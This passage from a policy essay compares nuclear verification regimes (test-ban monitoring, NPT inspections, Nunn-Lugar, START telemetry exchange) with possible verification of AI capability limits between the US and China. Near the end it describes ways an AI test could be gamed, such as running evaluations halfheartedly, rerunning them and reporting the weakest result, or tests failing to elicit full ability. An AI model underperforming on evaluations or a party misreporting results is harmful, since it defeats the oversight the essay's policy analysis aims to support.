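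The network that came out of the talks has about 300 stations around the world that pick up shock waves, underwater sound and radioactive particles, but it has no satellites. An office in Vienna sends every member the data and its own analysis, and helps countries that don't have enough experts. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* provides for a single approved list of inspection equipment.

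The two sides compromised on secret evidence. A country may use technical information from its own satellites and sensors to request an inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must vote for the inspection before it can go ahead. China had wanted a two-thirds majority, while the United States had wanted inspections to go ahead unless the council voted to stop them. Nobody has tried the procedure because the treaty hasn't come into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it. The stations are working nonetheless, and they detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

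Data sharing would be much harder to arrange for AI than for nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the testing country cooperates, and sharing the recordings doesn't help anybody build a bomb. An AI model's hacking ability produces no signal that other countries can detect, and the record of a successful hacking test may contain a working attack. Sharing data would therefore be safe mostly for tests on public models, like the reference tests described earlier.

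The compromise over secret evidence may be more useful. Suppose American testers used a secret technique to find that a Chinese model was over an agreed limit. China would object, as it did in the 1990s, that it couldn't check the result without seeing the technique. The two states could agree in advance that secret methods may guide the search but don't count as proof. The Americans would then have to show the breach with the standard kit. A breach that only the secret technique could reveal would go unpunished, but the Americans would know about it and could decide whether to stay in the agreement. The two states would have no council of 51 countries to settle their disputes, so they would have to choose a small panel they both trusted.

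### Paying the side that gives more

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set very unequal terms for inspection. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. All other members promised never to get any, and only they had to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In return, the treaty recognized their right to nuclear energy, promised them help with it, and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The countries without nuclear weapons also had their own reason to join, because inspections would help assure each of them that its neighbors weren't building a bomb.

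During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and Italy objected on commercial grounds. Their growing nuclear industries competed with American and British companies, and they feared that inspectors would take their industrial secrets while their competitors' plants went uninspected. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to the same inspectors, except those directly important to national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

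These inspections had almost no value as a check on compliance, because everyone knew that both countries had nuclear weapons and would keep making them. The two governments wanted to show that inspection wouldn't put a company at a disadvantage, and they could do this safely because they kept their military plants closed to inspectors. The agency has inspected only a few of the American plants on offer, since it would rather spend its budget elsewhere. The negotiators also promised that inspectors would focus on certain "strategic points" in a plant, which reduced how much of the rest they needed to see.

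In 1983 a group of countries with uranium-enrichment technology worked out how to inspect centrifuge enrichment plants. These plants are especially sensitive because anyone who learns how to build the centrifuges has come much closer to building a bomb. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to check that nobody has rearranged the pipes to make weapons material. They may measure how enriched the uranium is, but they may not look inside the centrifuges.

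The United States could make an AI version of the 1967 offers by letting Chinese testers examine American companies' public models under the same rules it wanted Chinese companies to accept. This would partly answer Beijing's demand for proof that American companies face equal rules. Washington would give up little, because Chinese researchers already use those models through proxies. But in 1967 the United States could safely open its civilian nuclear plants because it kept its most dangerous technology in military ones. In AI, private companies own the most dangerous models. An offer limited to models already on sale would leave out Mythos 5, and including it would be a major concession.

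Nuclear help also shows how compensation can go wrong. Canada and the United States helped India set up a research reactor on the understanding that India would use it peacefully, and in 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from that reactor. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the test still alarmed the suppliers into tightening their export rules. In the same decade A. Q. Khan, who worked for a contractor in the Netherlands, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, where they became the basis of a weapons program. The Dutch couldn't get the designs back, and AI methods or model weights would be just as hard to recover.

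The United States later tried offering money. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Congress created a program named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It paid for Russia and other former Soviet republics to dismantle missiles, submarines and bombers, and to guard dangerous materials. The work helped take more than 7,000 nuclear warheads out of service. The program also gave the Americans access, because they insisted on checking how their money was spent.

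Russia accepted this from a position of weakness. It was nearly broke, had more weapons than it could look after, and wanted to get rid of many of them anyway. Even then, American money did not always buy access. The United States spent about $300 million on a fortified store for plutonium from Russian weapons, but the two governments never agreed on measurements that would show what Russia was putting into it. As Russia recovered, it became less willing to host Americans, and it let the main agreement lapse in 2013.

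Unlike Russia in 1992, China today doesn't need American money. It also isn't looking for help getting rid of its best models. Payment might still work for smaller things, such as the secure building and guarded computers a sealed test would need. But the earlier estimates suggest that the trailing state's testers lack access and skill more than money.

### Equal exchanges of missile-test data

Inspection often expanded from one treaty to the next. Under the INF Treaty, both superpowers practiced inspection on medium-range missiles before they opened their long-range ones. NTI describes the treaty as an example for CFE and the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones and had no known major failures, although several of the weaker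 ones had missed serious cheating. Baker expects that AI agreements could follow the same path, using chip inspections.

One rule Baker imagines would stop a company from training a model once its hacking ability reached a certain level on "some objective benchmark". Chips could help enforce such a rule by recording which model the company was training and how it scored. But their records wouldn't show whether the test had brought out the model's full ability, so Baker's optimism applies more to limits on training than to disputes between unequal testers.

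START also required the two sides to share telemetry, the measurements of speed, fuel and warhead release that a missile radios back during a test flight. In the 1970s both superpowers had listened in on each other's tests, until the Soviet Union began encrypting more and more of its signals and the United States complained that it could no longer check compliance. START banned most encryption and required the side that ran a test to hand over its recordings after each flight and explain how to read them. The data helped both sides check that missiles stayed within the treaty's limits on how much weight they could carry and how many warheads they held.

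By the time the two countries negotiated New START, signed in 2010, an equal exchange of telemetry no longer benefited them equally. Russia was testing new missiles, while the United States was mostly firing old ones to make sure they still worked. American engineers would learn about designs they hadn't seen before, while Russian engineers would mostly get more data about missiles they had studied for decades. Russia also worried that its data would help American missile defenses, and it resisted the exchange. The new treaty had no limit on missile weight, so neither side strictly needed telemetry to verify it.

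Maurer (2018) notes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that states often seek advantage through arms control, including by putting equal limits on technologies that help their rivals more. An equal exchange of data can likewise favor one side. The New START negotiators settled on a weak form of data exchange, in which both sides would share data on the same number of missile launches, up to five a year, and each would choose which of its own launches to include. Russia could therefore withhold data on its newest missiles. The Americans got less information but preserved the practice of sharing data, which continued until Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023.

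This is a closer match for AI than most missile inspections. Each state would test its own models and hand over some of the records instead of admitting visitors. If both shared records from five models a year, the state with the stronger models would reveal more, just as Russia would have. Letting each state choose which of its models to include would fix that, but it would pick the ones it least minded revealing. The exchange would then build habits of contact and perhaps a shared format for test records, but it would reveal very little about the models that most worried each government.

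Missile data also came with a check that AI records lack. Under START the missile had to broadcast its measurements openly, so the other side could record the signals and compare them with the tapes it later received, which made faking a tape risky. An AI test happens inside a building, where a rival can't listen in. The owner could run the test halfheartedly, or run it 20 times and hand over the least impressive result. Special hardware like that in Harack and Trager's proposal could expose missing runs on the monitored computers, but not a lack of effort.
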